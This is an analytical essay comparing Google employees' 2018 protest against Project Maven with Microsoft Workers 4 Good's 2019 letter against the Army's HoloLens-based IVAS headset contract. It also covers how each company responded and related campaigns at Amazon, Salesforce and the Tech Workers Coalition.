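# Microsoft Workers 4 Good and Google's Project Maven Protest Compared

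## The two contracts and what the employees asked for

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses artificial intelligence to find objects in drone footage, and Google let the contract expire without seeking another. In February 2019 a group called Microsoft Workers 4 Good demanded that Microsoft cancel a US Army contract for headsets based on HoloLens, its augmented-reality device, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view, but Microsoft kept the contract. Google signed a new Pentagon agreement over staff objections in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, still used the events of 2018 as the benchmark for employee influence.

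### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017, when its drones were collecting more video than analysts could review. According to Air University, the US Air Force's educational institution, the programme's first task was to develop computer-vision software that would take over part of that work. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that first disclosed Google's role, reported that the software was to recognize objects in as many as 38 categories. The software also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came to and left different places.

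A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". By this account, Google had provided little more than a tool anyone could download. Internal documents suggest that it was more closely involved. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on a project timeline in which a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept adjusting the product with the military, including its user interface.

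Google won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor through ECS Federal, and the terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. In the leaked emails, executives debated whether to announce the deal. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that it would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, thought that the news would get out anyway and that Google should release it on its own terms. Google did not announce the deal. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most staff outside the cloud unit knew nothing of the contract until February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. The press reported the contract in early March.

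The contract's value was also disputed. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that it was "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, written in September 2017, Black valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept interpreted the last figure as revenue that Google expected, but Black's sentence is about the programme's spending and doesn't specify how much of it Google hoped to receive. In June 2018 Greene conceded in a note to staff that the contract "actually was a different number" from the one she had given. She did not give the correct figure in the passages that Bloomberg News quoted.

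Google's sales staff wanted the work for more than the money, even counting the larger sums. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, and she described the fast-tracking of Google's security certification that came with it as "priceless". The Pentagon had just announced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a planned contract worth up to $10 billion that would move the military's computing to a single cloud provider. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that executives saw the small subcontract as leverage for winning bigger ones.

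### The Army headset

Microsoft's contract became public without a leak. The Army awarded it on 20 November 2018, and the press was reporting it by 28 November. Fenlon's *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees* gave the price as $479,197,708.33. The contract covered prototypes for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), the Army's programme to build a headset for soldiers. Microsoft had to deliver 2,500 headsets within two years and show that it could manufacture at full scale. The Army might eventually buy more than 100,000. HoloLens had sold about 50,000 units by late 2018, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018), so the Army could end up buying more headsets than all other customers combined.

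The Army was equally open about the headset's purpose. In a programme description quoted by Bloomberg News, it said the aim was to "increase lethality" by helping soldiers "detect, decide and engage before the enemy". The US and Israeli militaries had already used HoloLens for training, but the new headset was also for combat. The Army wanted it to have night vision and thermal sensing and to monitor the wearer's vital signs. *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* (Fleishman, 2018) also listed machine learning to identify objects and targets, and algorithms to suggest routes and spot threats such as tripwires. Maven's software and the Army's headset therefore shared a function: both would automatically recognise objects that a soldier or an analyst might treat as targets, though the headset would do so in front of the soldier's eyes.

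### Who wrote the Microsoft letter

Little is known about Microsoft Workers 4 Good. The group first appeared at the end of January 2019 as a Twitter account focused on Microsoft's political action committee, which decides which politicians receive money donated by employees, according to The Register's *Microsoft 'welcomes dialog' over HoloLens use by the military* (2019). Its stated mission was to "empower every worker to hold Microsoft accountable to their stated values", as quoted in MacSurfer's *Microsoft workers protest*. On Friday 22 February, two days before the company was due to present the second HoloLens in Barcelona, the group published an open letter titled "HoloLens For Good, Not War". A small group inside the company wrote the letter, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, and signed it "Microsoft Workers" without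 giving names. Gizmodo noted at the time that it was unknown whether any of the signatories had worked on HoloLens, which matters because much of the letter is written on behalf of the engineers who had.

Microsoft employees had already sent two open letters about government contracts. There is no evidence that the same people wrote all three, but the letters share themes and some wording.

The earlier Microsoft letter, from June 2018, concerned a $19.4 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was then facing a public outcry over the separation of migrant children from their parents. The signatories asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, adopt a policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law, and commit to "transparency and review" for its government contracts in general. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to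 Cancel ICE Contract* noted the similarity to the Google employees' petition, from which the letter clearly borrows. In both, employees tell their company to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" binding itself and its contractors.

In October 2018 an unspecified number of people signing as "employees of Microsoft" urged the company not to bid for JEDI. They quoted a Pentagon official, John Gibson, who had said the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". They complained that they could hardly know what they would be building because the contract was so secretive. CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reported that they also argued JEDI should go before the company's internal AI ethics committee under Microsoft's own published guidelines. The letter appeared hours after the deadline, too late to stop Microsoft's bid, and the company said it could not verify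 the letter's authenticity.

Later that month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote on the company's blog that Microsoft would keep supplying the US military and that employees who preferred other work could look for a different project or team. Employees responded to that offer in the February letter.

### The two texts compared

Google's petition dates from early April 2018. Global News reproduced it in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, and BuzzFeed News did the same with the Microsoft letter. Both are short, and their demands are very similar except at the end.

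| | Google petition, April 2018 | Microsoft letter, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The single contract | "Cancel this project immediately" | "Cancel the IVAS contract" |
| Weapons work in general | Neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" | "Cease developing any and all weapons technologies" |
| Published policy | Draft, publicize and enforce the ban as company policy | Draft a "public-facing acceptable use policy" that clarifies the commitment |
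| Outside review | No demand | An independent, external ethics board with power to enforce the policy and publicly validate compliance |

Google's petitioners asked for a broader ban than Microsoft's employees did. Their term, "warfare technology", was broad enough to cover software that only sorts video, and they extended the ban to contractors. They needed a broad term because Google's executives maintained that Maven was not a weapon. Greene had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not launch weapons. The petitioners replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to assist in those same tasks. Microsoft's employees could use a narrower term because lethality was the stated goal in an Army document. They accepted that the company had licensed technology to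 the military before, but they drew the line at weapons development and said Microsoft had now crossed it for the first time.

The employees' reasons also differed. Much of the Google petition appeals to the company's self-interest. Employees warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They argued that Microsoft and Amazon's participation was no defence, because Google's motto, "don't be evil", and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They also argued on moral grounds that Google cannot outsource responsibility for its technology to third parties. The Microsoft letter has almost nothing about brand or recruitment. Microsoft employees wrote that the headset would turn war into a "video game" and distance soldiers from the bloodshed, and that they did not want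 to become "war profiteers". Most of their remaining argument is about consent.

The Microsoft employees wrote that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help architects design buildings or teach people to perform surgery. Those engineers had "lost their ability to make decisions about what they work on". Smith's offer of a transfer did not satisfy the employees because it let engineers leave a project whose purpose they knew, but did nothing about code already in the product. The contract had been public from the start, but that did not help engineers who had done their work before it existed.

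The complaint is partly weak because HoloLens was a general-purpose device, and Microsoft may have had no combat use to disclose before the Army called for bids. Armies were also already training with it. The letter makes a stronger case for a rule set in advance, so that engineers know which uses the company has excluded, whoever the later buyers are. The employees asked for such a rule and compared it with Microsoft's existing guidelines on accessibility and security.

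The demand for an external board came from a second grievance, about Microsoft's existing review body for AI, AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research). In their letter, the employees called it "opaque to Microsoft workers" and "clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development". Gizmodo reported that AETHER consisted of top executives applying tenets that most employees apparently did not know, and Microsoft declined to explain how it worked. The employees gave no evidence that AETHER had ever examined the headset contract; they inferred its weakness from Microsoft's decision to sign. Their requests became more demanding over eight months. In June they sought review in general terms, in October they wanted AETHER to do its job, and by February they had given up on it and wanted outsiders with powers of enforcement. Google's petitioners had no such experience with an internal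 review body. Google had yet to publish its AI Principles, the rules for its AI work that followed in June 2018, and the petitioners were content to let the company enforce its own policy.

### On what ground employees claim a say

Management normally decides which contracts a company takes, so a protest of this kind needs some account of why employees should have a voice. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, looked for such accounts in 25 collective actions over AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020, ten of them directed at specific corporate contracts. They found three kinds of claim:

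- *Subjection*: the system acts on the workers themselves, as with the British Uber drivers who sued over an algorithm that fired people.
- *Product of one's labour*: the workers made the thing and feel responsible for the use others put it to.
- *Proximate knowledge*: the workers know the system closely enough to see dangers that others miss. In 1986, for example, a group of computer scientists warned President Reagan that the software for his missile defence plan would be too error-prone to run responsibly.

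Nedzhvetskaya and Tan classify the Maven petition and all three Microsoft letters only under "product of one's labour". The headset letter matches that label almost word for word, with the phrases "tools we built" and "a say in how our work is used". Neither protest rests on subjection, since the people in the drone footage or seen through the headset do not work for Google or Microsoft.

The coding is arguably too tidy on proximate knowledge. Google's petitioners described Maven as insiders, calling it a "customized AI surveillance engine", and disputed Greene's assurances by pointing to what such software could do after delivery. Microsoft's employees argued nearly the opposite, that the people who build a system are often the last to learn its purpose. They also wrote "as employees and shareholders", but the scheme has no category for claims based on ownership. When Google's petitioners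 warned about brand and talent, they claimed no right to decide, so executives could act on those warnings as ordinary business advice without conceding any authority.

The study's other tool, a model of how a workplace handles a reported harm, distinguishes the two cases better. In the model, someone identifies the harm, management decides whether and under what rules to deal with it, and a response follows. Workers turn to collective action when they lose the argument at one of these steps. At Google the dispute was largely about identification, because executives denied that a "non-offensive" image-sorting tool did harm of the kind the petitioners feared. Microsoft's employees contested the decision itself and the closed committee that was supposed to inform it, since they had no need to argue over what the headset was for. Unlike Google's employees, they also asked for someone outside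 the company to check the decision.

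## How employees applied pressure and how each company answered

### The campaign inside Google

Google's executives first tried to settle the dispute through discussion. In late February 2018 an employee wrote an unauthorised post about Maven on the company's internal social network, and the argument spread. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes an all-hands meeting in March at which a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that the contract was not acceptable. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that she already had a powerful voice in being able to ask the question there. Management then held three town halls on the ethics of AI. An attendee told Gizmodo that both supporters and opponents of Maven spoke there and stressed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of machine learning.

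To push Google to a decision, the opponents made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting, kept a count of colleagues who quit over it, handed out stickers and posted mocking memes. They also collected signatures on their petition to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In April someone leaked the petition to the New York Times, which made the dispute public. On 31 May, The Intercept published leaked emails from the sales team about how much the work might grow. Google announced its retreat the next day, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the emails forced it.

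The petition had about 3,100 signatures when outside researchers wrote in support of it, nearly 4,000 when Gizmodo reported on it in May, and more than 4,000 by 1 June. Later counts are higher, with TechSpot giving more than 4,600 and Kowitt nearly 5,000. Bloomberg News calculated that 4,000 people were roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff, so the highest count would be about 6%. Google's management told Kowitt that the activists were a small but vocal group who did not speak for employees at large. The counts support the description "small", but nobody polled the roughly 94% of staff who did not sign.

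The researchers' letter gave the petitioners support from outside Google. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, published it as *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. The signatories asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They gave little weight to Google's assurance that people would check every flagged image, because they expected human review to be cut back as commanders came to trust the software. By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signatures, including that of Terry Winograd of Stanford, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate work.

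About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo, which interviewed several of them in May, called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work like Maven's. Others complained that executives had become secretive and stopped listening, or cited Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, told Bloomberg News that management had communicated poorly about the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, told Kowitt she objected because her own work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

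Other engineers stayed at Google but refused a particular task. Earlier in 2018, a group in the cloud division, which colleagues came to call the Group of Nine, declined to build an air gap. Commercial cloud providers usually keep many customers' data on shared machines, whereas an air gap physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. National security agencies want that separation. Amazon and Microsoft could offer it, but Google could not, and would struggle to win sensitive military work without it.

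The sources disagree about what the refusal achieved. One person told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and said the company would postpone the air gap. Another said the group had only reduced its scope. Bloomberg News could not establish whether Google had dropped the air gap or still planned to build it, and noted that the work was not technically very difficult, so Google could easily have assigned it to other engineers. The refusal may have mattered more as an example. Current and former employees described it as a catalyst for the larger protests, although they spoke anonymously and the engineers' admirers had reason to give them credit.

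### What Google conceded in June 2018

On Friday 1 June Diane Greene told her cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The petitioners had asked Google to cancel the project immediately. Google instead chose not to renew the contract, and kept working on Maven for the second half of its 18-month term.

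What Greene promised about other military work is less clear. In a celebratory email to the petition's signatories, seen by Bloomberg News, the organizers wrote that she had said Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". People who knew of the announcement told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. Both accounts could be true if "similar" covered very few contracts, and Google had not yet defined the word.

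Greene gave a commercial reason. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* relayed Gizmodo's report that she called the backlash "terrible for the company" and said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. She added that Google had taken the contract when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Pichai was less willing to credit the protest. He told a conference later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum," and said he had listened to the people actually building AI. Greene's account is more persuasive because she gave it to her own staff on the day of the announcement and it reflected poorly on management.

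A week later, Greene withdrew her $9 million figure in a note to staff. She wrote that she had not done so sooner because, "in the current climate of leaks", a correction would itself leak and start another round of press coverage. Leaks had helped the protesters expose the contract, but they also discouraged Greene from correcting a false number. She also acknowledged in the note a "trust issue" that had developed over the previous five months.

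Google remained partly involved in the programme after its contract ended. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service, without the specialised AI tools. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. He did not name the company or specify which tasks it would run on Google's servers.

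### The AI Principles and their revision

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Besides seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although Google would proceed where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
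- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance tools that breach "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's limits were much narrower than the petitioners' proposed ban on all "warfare technology", and might not even have excluded Maven. Google had always maintained that the software was meant to sort images for human analysts, which would mean its "principal purpose" was not to injure anyone. Opponents could reply that picking out targets in drone footage "directly" facilitates injury, but the text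 left Google to decide between the two readings. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could stop the company from taking on a similar programme.

Google was also the only enforcer of the principles. In an update six months later, it described three internal review groups: a responsible innovation team that made the first assessment, a panel of senior experts from across the parent company, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews, approving most projects, changing some and holding back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition tool. In their email of 1 June, the petition's organizers had urged colleagues to look closely at how Google would govern the principles and to "ensure that we are not cut out of the process". None of the three groups gave rank-and-file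 employees a vote. Google planned an outside advisory group, but it disbanded its AI advisory council in April 2019 after employees objected to a member who headed the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. A spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* that the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". Google also said that parts of the work fell outside its government certifications at the time. The second reason might have been enough on its own. Google held a "Moderate" federal security approval while Amazon and Microsoft held "High" ones, and analysts had considered Google a long shot even before the protests. The Group of Nine's refusal to build the air gap may have contributed to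 the certification problem, because the air gap was one of the features Google lacked for sensitive work. No one at Google has confirmed that, and the company was already behind its rivals before the engineers refused.

The published limits lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google deleted the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) found the deletion by comparing the page with earlier screenshots (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises.

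Google explained the change in general terms in its official posts from that period. In *Responsible AI*, it wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that "democracies should lead" in the global competition over AI. Google still committed to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weighing benefits against risks case by case. It thus kept the flexible parts of the 2018 list and dropped the two categorical commitments that mattered most to the Maven protesters, on weapons and surveillance. Its stated reasons don't explain why a company that wants democracies to lead in AI must be free to build weapons, although the post's reference to "national security" suggests the answer. By the time Google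 signed its 2026 Pentagon agreement, which Nolan reported, employees no longer had a published weapons ban to cite.

### Microsoft's refusal

The Microsoft protest was much smaller and moved faster. More than 50 employees had signed the letter on the day it appeared, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft workers call for end to Pentagon contract*. Organizers told CNN within days that the count had passed 100. There is no independent count, and Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* attributed the commonly quoted figure of 250 to the Microsoft Workers 4 Good Twitter account.

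Even if the count of 250 signers is right, they made up only about 0.2% of Microsoft's workforce, which Fortune (2016) put at nearly 113,000 at the end of 2015. The share would be below 0.2% if the workforce had passed 125,000 by 2019. About 5% of Google's employees had signed the petition there, some 25 times the share at Microsoft. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft's employees, because the Google organizers had months to gather names, while the last Microsoft count dates from the days after the letter was published. But there is no sign that the letter went on to attract thousands of signatures.

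There is no documented case of a Microsoft employee resigning or refusing to work over the headset. About 100 of the roughly 1,500 people on the company's augmented-reality team later left within a year, and ChannelNews' *Mass Microsoft Exodus As Employees Quit* reported that at least 40 of them went to Meta. Former employees said rivals offered to double their salaries, which is enough to explain the departures without the Army contract.

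Microsoft had set out its position four months before the letter, in October 2018, when the dispute was over JEDI. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military*, Brad Smith argued first from loyalty, writing that Microsoft had supplied the Defense Department for four decades and that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. He also argued that the rules for AI should come through the democratic process, since the US military answers to elected civilians and laws had dealt with chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons before. Microsoft would push for such rules, he wrote, and would lose some of its chance to do so if it left the market.

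That last argument works only if a supplier uses its position to press for limits. Smith pointed to Microsoft's record on government surveillance and cyber weapons, but he named no military use that the company would refuse. He acknowledged that some employees lived in or were citizens of other countries and might not want to work on certain projects. He offered transfers to them and to anyone else who objected.

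Microsoft Workers 4 Good, who called themselves "a global coalition of Microsoft workers", objected that a transfer did not help engineers who had not known what their work was for. They also rejected Smith's view that only government should set the limits. "Intent to harm is not an acceptable use of our technology," they wrote in a passage that TechYes reproduced, and they wanted Microsoft to adopt that as its own rule whatever the law allowed.

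Microsoft did not address these points. In a statement that GeekWire published in full, it referred back to Smith's post, said it had heard from many employees during the autumn, and repeated its commitment to supplying the Defense Department. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied in a CNN interview in Barcelona on 25 February. He called the contract a "principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He said the question was how a responsible corporate citizen should act in a democracy, not what a group of employees wanted, whether they numbered 50 or "even 100,000".

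Since 100,000 was close to Microsoft's whole workforce, Nadella was in effect saying that no number of signatures would have changed the answer. Pichai had made much the same claim with his remark about referendums, but only after giving the petitioners part of what they wanted. Nadella's argument has some merit, because a few hundred engineers have no obvious right to overrule an elected government on how it equips its army. But it is weaker as a reply to this letter, because the employees were not trying to stop the Army from buying headsets elsewhere, and Microsoft would not have overruled the government by declining the contract.

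Microsoft met none of the employees' three demands. It kept the contract and continued developing what the employees called weapons technology. It is not known to have published the acceptable use policy they asked for or set up an independent ethics board with enforcement powers, and it did not mention either in its statement.

### The headset after the protest

Two years later, on 31 March 2021, the Army expanded the programme by awarding Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, for headsets to equip more than 120,000 soldiers (Fortune, 2021). The award fell on Transgender Day of Visibility, and Microsoft Workers 4 Good, still active on Twitter, responded that it would rather Microsoft "used today to stand up for Transgender people everywhere" than build weapons of war (PC Gamer, *Microsoft signs $22 billion Army contract for military HoloLens gear*).

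Soldiers turned out to be a more serious obstacle than employees. In a field test in May and June 2022, the goggles caused headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) reported, from a summary by the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that more than 80% of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours. In its published assessment of the first version, DOT&E found that most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom and that they preferred their existing night-vision equipment. The Army had bought the goggles to make soldiers more lethal, but soldiers complained that they had difficulty shooting and could not tell friend from foe.

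In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the entire contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. Breaking Defense reported that the programme was years behind schedule and that the Army was considering a new competition to replace it. The Army approved the transfer on 10 April. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that Microsoft had already delivered everything on order, including 400 headsets of the latest version, so Anduril took over the software and the upkeep of existing devices and had no new hardware to build. The Army then cancelled the next operational test and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS in future, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. It opened a successor programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

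Microsoft gave up the contract six years after its employees had asked it to. No source connects the two events. The reported causes are the delays and soldiers' negative assessment of the equipment. The Army kept looking for a similar headset.

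## Campaigns at Amazon and Salesforce, and the Tech Workers Coalition

Google's retreat from Maven on 1 June 2018 gave employees elsewhere an example to copy. By the end of that month, staff at Microsoft, then Amazon, then Salesforce had written letters against government contracts, as Tarnoff recounts in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*. The campaigns shared the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt. Unlike the Maven protest, all three letters dealt with immigration enforcement, and they appeared while the separation of migrant families at the border was in the news.

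### Amazon and face recognition

Amazon released Rekognition, its image and face recognition service, in 2016. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that the company was marketing it to police. In June, employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, saying that the ACLU's findings "troubled" them, according to *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018). Their main demands were that Amazon stop selling face recognition to law enforcement and that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, stop hosting Palantir, a data analytics company whose software helped ICE carry out workplace raids and deportations.

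More than 100 Amazon employees signed the letter in June, and more than 450 had signed by October, according to a report by Trevor Timm that the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reposted in *Shock, Anger, Disappointment*. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 500 in June, which probably combines the later count with the original date. Whether the total was 450 or 500, the signers were about one in a thousand of Amazon's workers, many of whom were warehouse staff whom an internal office letter was unlikely to reach.

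Amazon's leaders responded to employees' concerns about Rekognition and ICE at an all-hands meeting in November 2018. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE* includes a transcript. Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, who then ran the cloud division. Jassy said that over half a million employees would hold a wide range of opinions, and that Amazon felt "really strongly" about Rekognition's value. He cited its use to fight human trafficking and find missing children. He said that customers who violated people's constitutional rights would lose access under the terms of service, and that government could help write any further rules. An employee told BuzzFeed News that it was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem", after the harm was done. Jassy did not explain how Amazon would find out what a police department was doing with the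 software.

In July 2019 a group of employees took him at his word and emailed internal mailing lists, demanding that Amazon remove Palantir from its cloud for violating the terms of service and make a public statement against ICE. Amazon is not known to have done either.

In June 2020, two days after IBM said it would stop selling face recognition software, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its own software, Rekognition. In May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

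Boag and colleagues present this as one of three successful tech-worker campaigns, but their own timeline suggests that employees played a modest part. Employees account for two of its seven entries, and the second, the July 2019 email, was about Palantir and ICE. The other entries include two academic studies. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle warned in 2016 that police were using face recognition without regulation, and Buolamwini and Gebru found in February 2018 that commercial systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin.

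Civil rights groups also appealed to Amazon before its employees did. Days before the employees' letter, the ACLU and its partners delivered more than 150,000 petition signatures, a letter from nearly 70 organizations and another from shareholders. In an ACLU test in July 2018, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. The following January, a coalition complained in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019) that Amazon had still not given Congress meaningful answers about its government customers.

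Amazon did not act on any of this for two years. It acted when tens of millions of people were protesting against the police killing of George Floyd and a competitor had just left the market. Microsoft suspended sales to police in the same period, which also suggests an industry-wide cause. Boag and colleagues make a more persuasive case for the earlier work when they argue that years of research and activism had given companies a worked-out response to use once the pressure came. Amazon's employees contributed to that work, but most of their evidence came from the ACLU.

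Amazon is not known to have lifted the ban since 2021. No law requires the ban, so the company could end it at any time. It is also narrower than the employees wanted. Boag and colleagues describe a ban on use by police departments, while the employees' letter covered law enforcement generally. The 2019 coalition had also complained about an FBI pilot.

Amazon's staff had more success with climate policy. In April 2019 employees backed a shareholder resolution calling for a plan to reduce the company's fossil fuel use. Shareholders rejected it by 70% to 30%, but the employees kept campaigning, and Amazon later pledged to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement ten years early. A year after the resolution, Amazon fired two employees who had publicly criticized its warehouse conditions. The two alleged retaliation, partly for their climate work, and the company settled with them for an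 undisclosed sum.

### Salesforce and the border agency

Salesforce, which sells software that organizations use to manage customers and staff, took on US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as a customer in March 2018. In June, staff learned that the agency was using three Salesforce products to recruit and to "manage border activities", according to Philanthropy New York's *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency* (2018). *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (Meyer, 2018) also lists tools for communicating with citizens. More than 650 employees, about 2% of a workforce of 30,000, signed a letter asking chief executive Marc Benioff to reconsider the contract.

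Benioff replied on 27 June in a memo that Bloomberg News obtained and Fortune republished in *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). He called family separation immoral, said he had written to the White House about it and praised employees for organizing in support of the families. He kept the contract, saying that Salesforce's software played no part in the separations. The company pledged $1 million to help affected families and offered to match employees' donations.

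His defence resembled Diane Greene's assurance that Google's software would not fly drones. Both executives said their product did not carry out the act people objected to. This was probably true of Salesforce, since its recruitment software did not itself separate children from their parents. But an agency needs staff to carry out any policy, and the employees objected to helping the agency as a whole.

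The donations did not end the dispute. In July, RAICES, a Texas legal aid charity for immigrants, turned down $250,000 from Salesforce because the company would not drop the contract, as ITPro reported in *Salesforce in fresh row over US immigration policy*. In August, the digital rights group Fight for the Future complained in *Salesforce CEO signs letter against immigration policies* (2018) that Benioff had signed a public letter condemning the government's immigration policies while the contract continued. When staff at GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, asked it to end a contract with ICE in 2019, it also kept the contract and promised money to groups that support immigrants.

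After the protest, Salesforce set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use under a new chief officer, Paula Goldman. In an interview quoted by HSToday, Benioff said the real problem had been that "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do". He thus treated the protest as evidence of a missing procedure, and he did not change his position on the particular customer the employees had asked about.

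It is unclear whether the 2018 contract is still in effect. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both CBP and ICE, remained a "well-established" Salesforce customer in 2026, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. In February 2026, more than 1,400 employees signed a new letter after press reports that Salesforce had offered AI technology to ICE to help it hire 10,000 agents quickly and vet tips from the public. They drafted it after Benioff joked to international staff at a company event that ICE agents were in the building, as HR Brew reported in *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026). The letter had twice as many signatures as the 2018 letter and made much the same complaint. If the reports are right, Salesforce was willing to sell recruitment tools to an immigration agency even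 after having an ethics office for seven years.

### What the Tech Workers Coalition did

The Tech Workers Coalition links many of these campaigns, though its role in them is easy to exaggerate. Rachel Melendes, a former tech company cafeteria worker who became a union organizer, and Matt Schaefer, a software engineer, founded it in 2014. They wanted engineers, cooks, content moderators and gig drivers to all see themselves as "tech workers" whose interests differed from management's. The coalition says it is not a union, but it helps people who want to form one. Volunteers run its local chapters, which began in the San Francisco Bay Area and spread to cities including New York, Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. The chapters hold meetings and training sessions, and thousands of members talk on Slack.

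The Tech Workers Coalition's best-documented organizing was for service workers. In 2017, members employed at Facebook handed out bilingual flyers, brought union organizers onto the campus as guests and helped cafeteria staff sign union cards. About 500 of those workers won a union that July, according to Tan and Redwine (2026) in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*. Both writers belong to the coalition and have an interest in its reputation, but their account is specific about who did what.

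There is less evidence of the coalition's role in the contract campaigns. The clearest example of its help is in the Maven protest. According to an organizer of the protest whom Tarnoff interviewed under the name Kim, the coalition started a public petition in April 2018 that called on Google to cancel the contract and on the whole industry to refuse Pentagon work. Workers at companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Kim also said that Google employees started the campaign themselves and ran it in small groups, mostly without central direction. This account doesn't support a Packt Hub podcast summary that credits the coalition with "facilitating" the Google protest.

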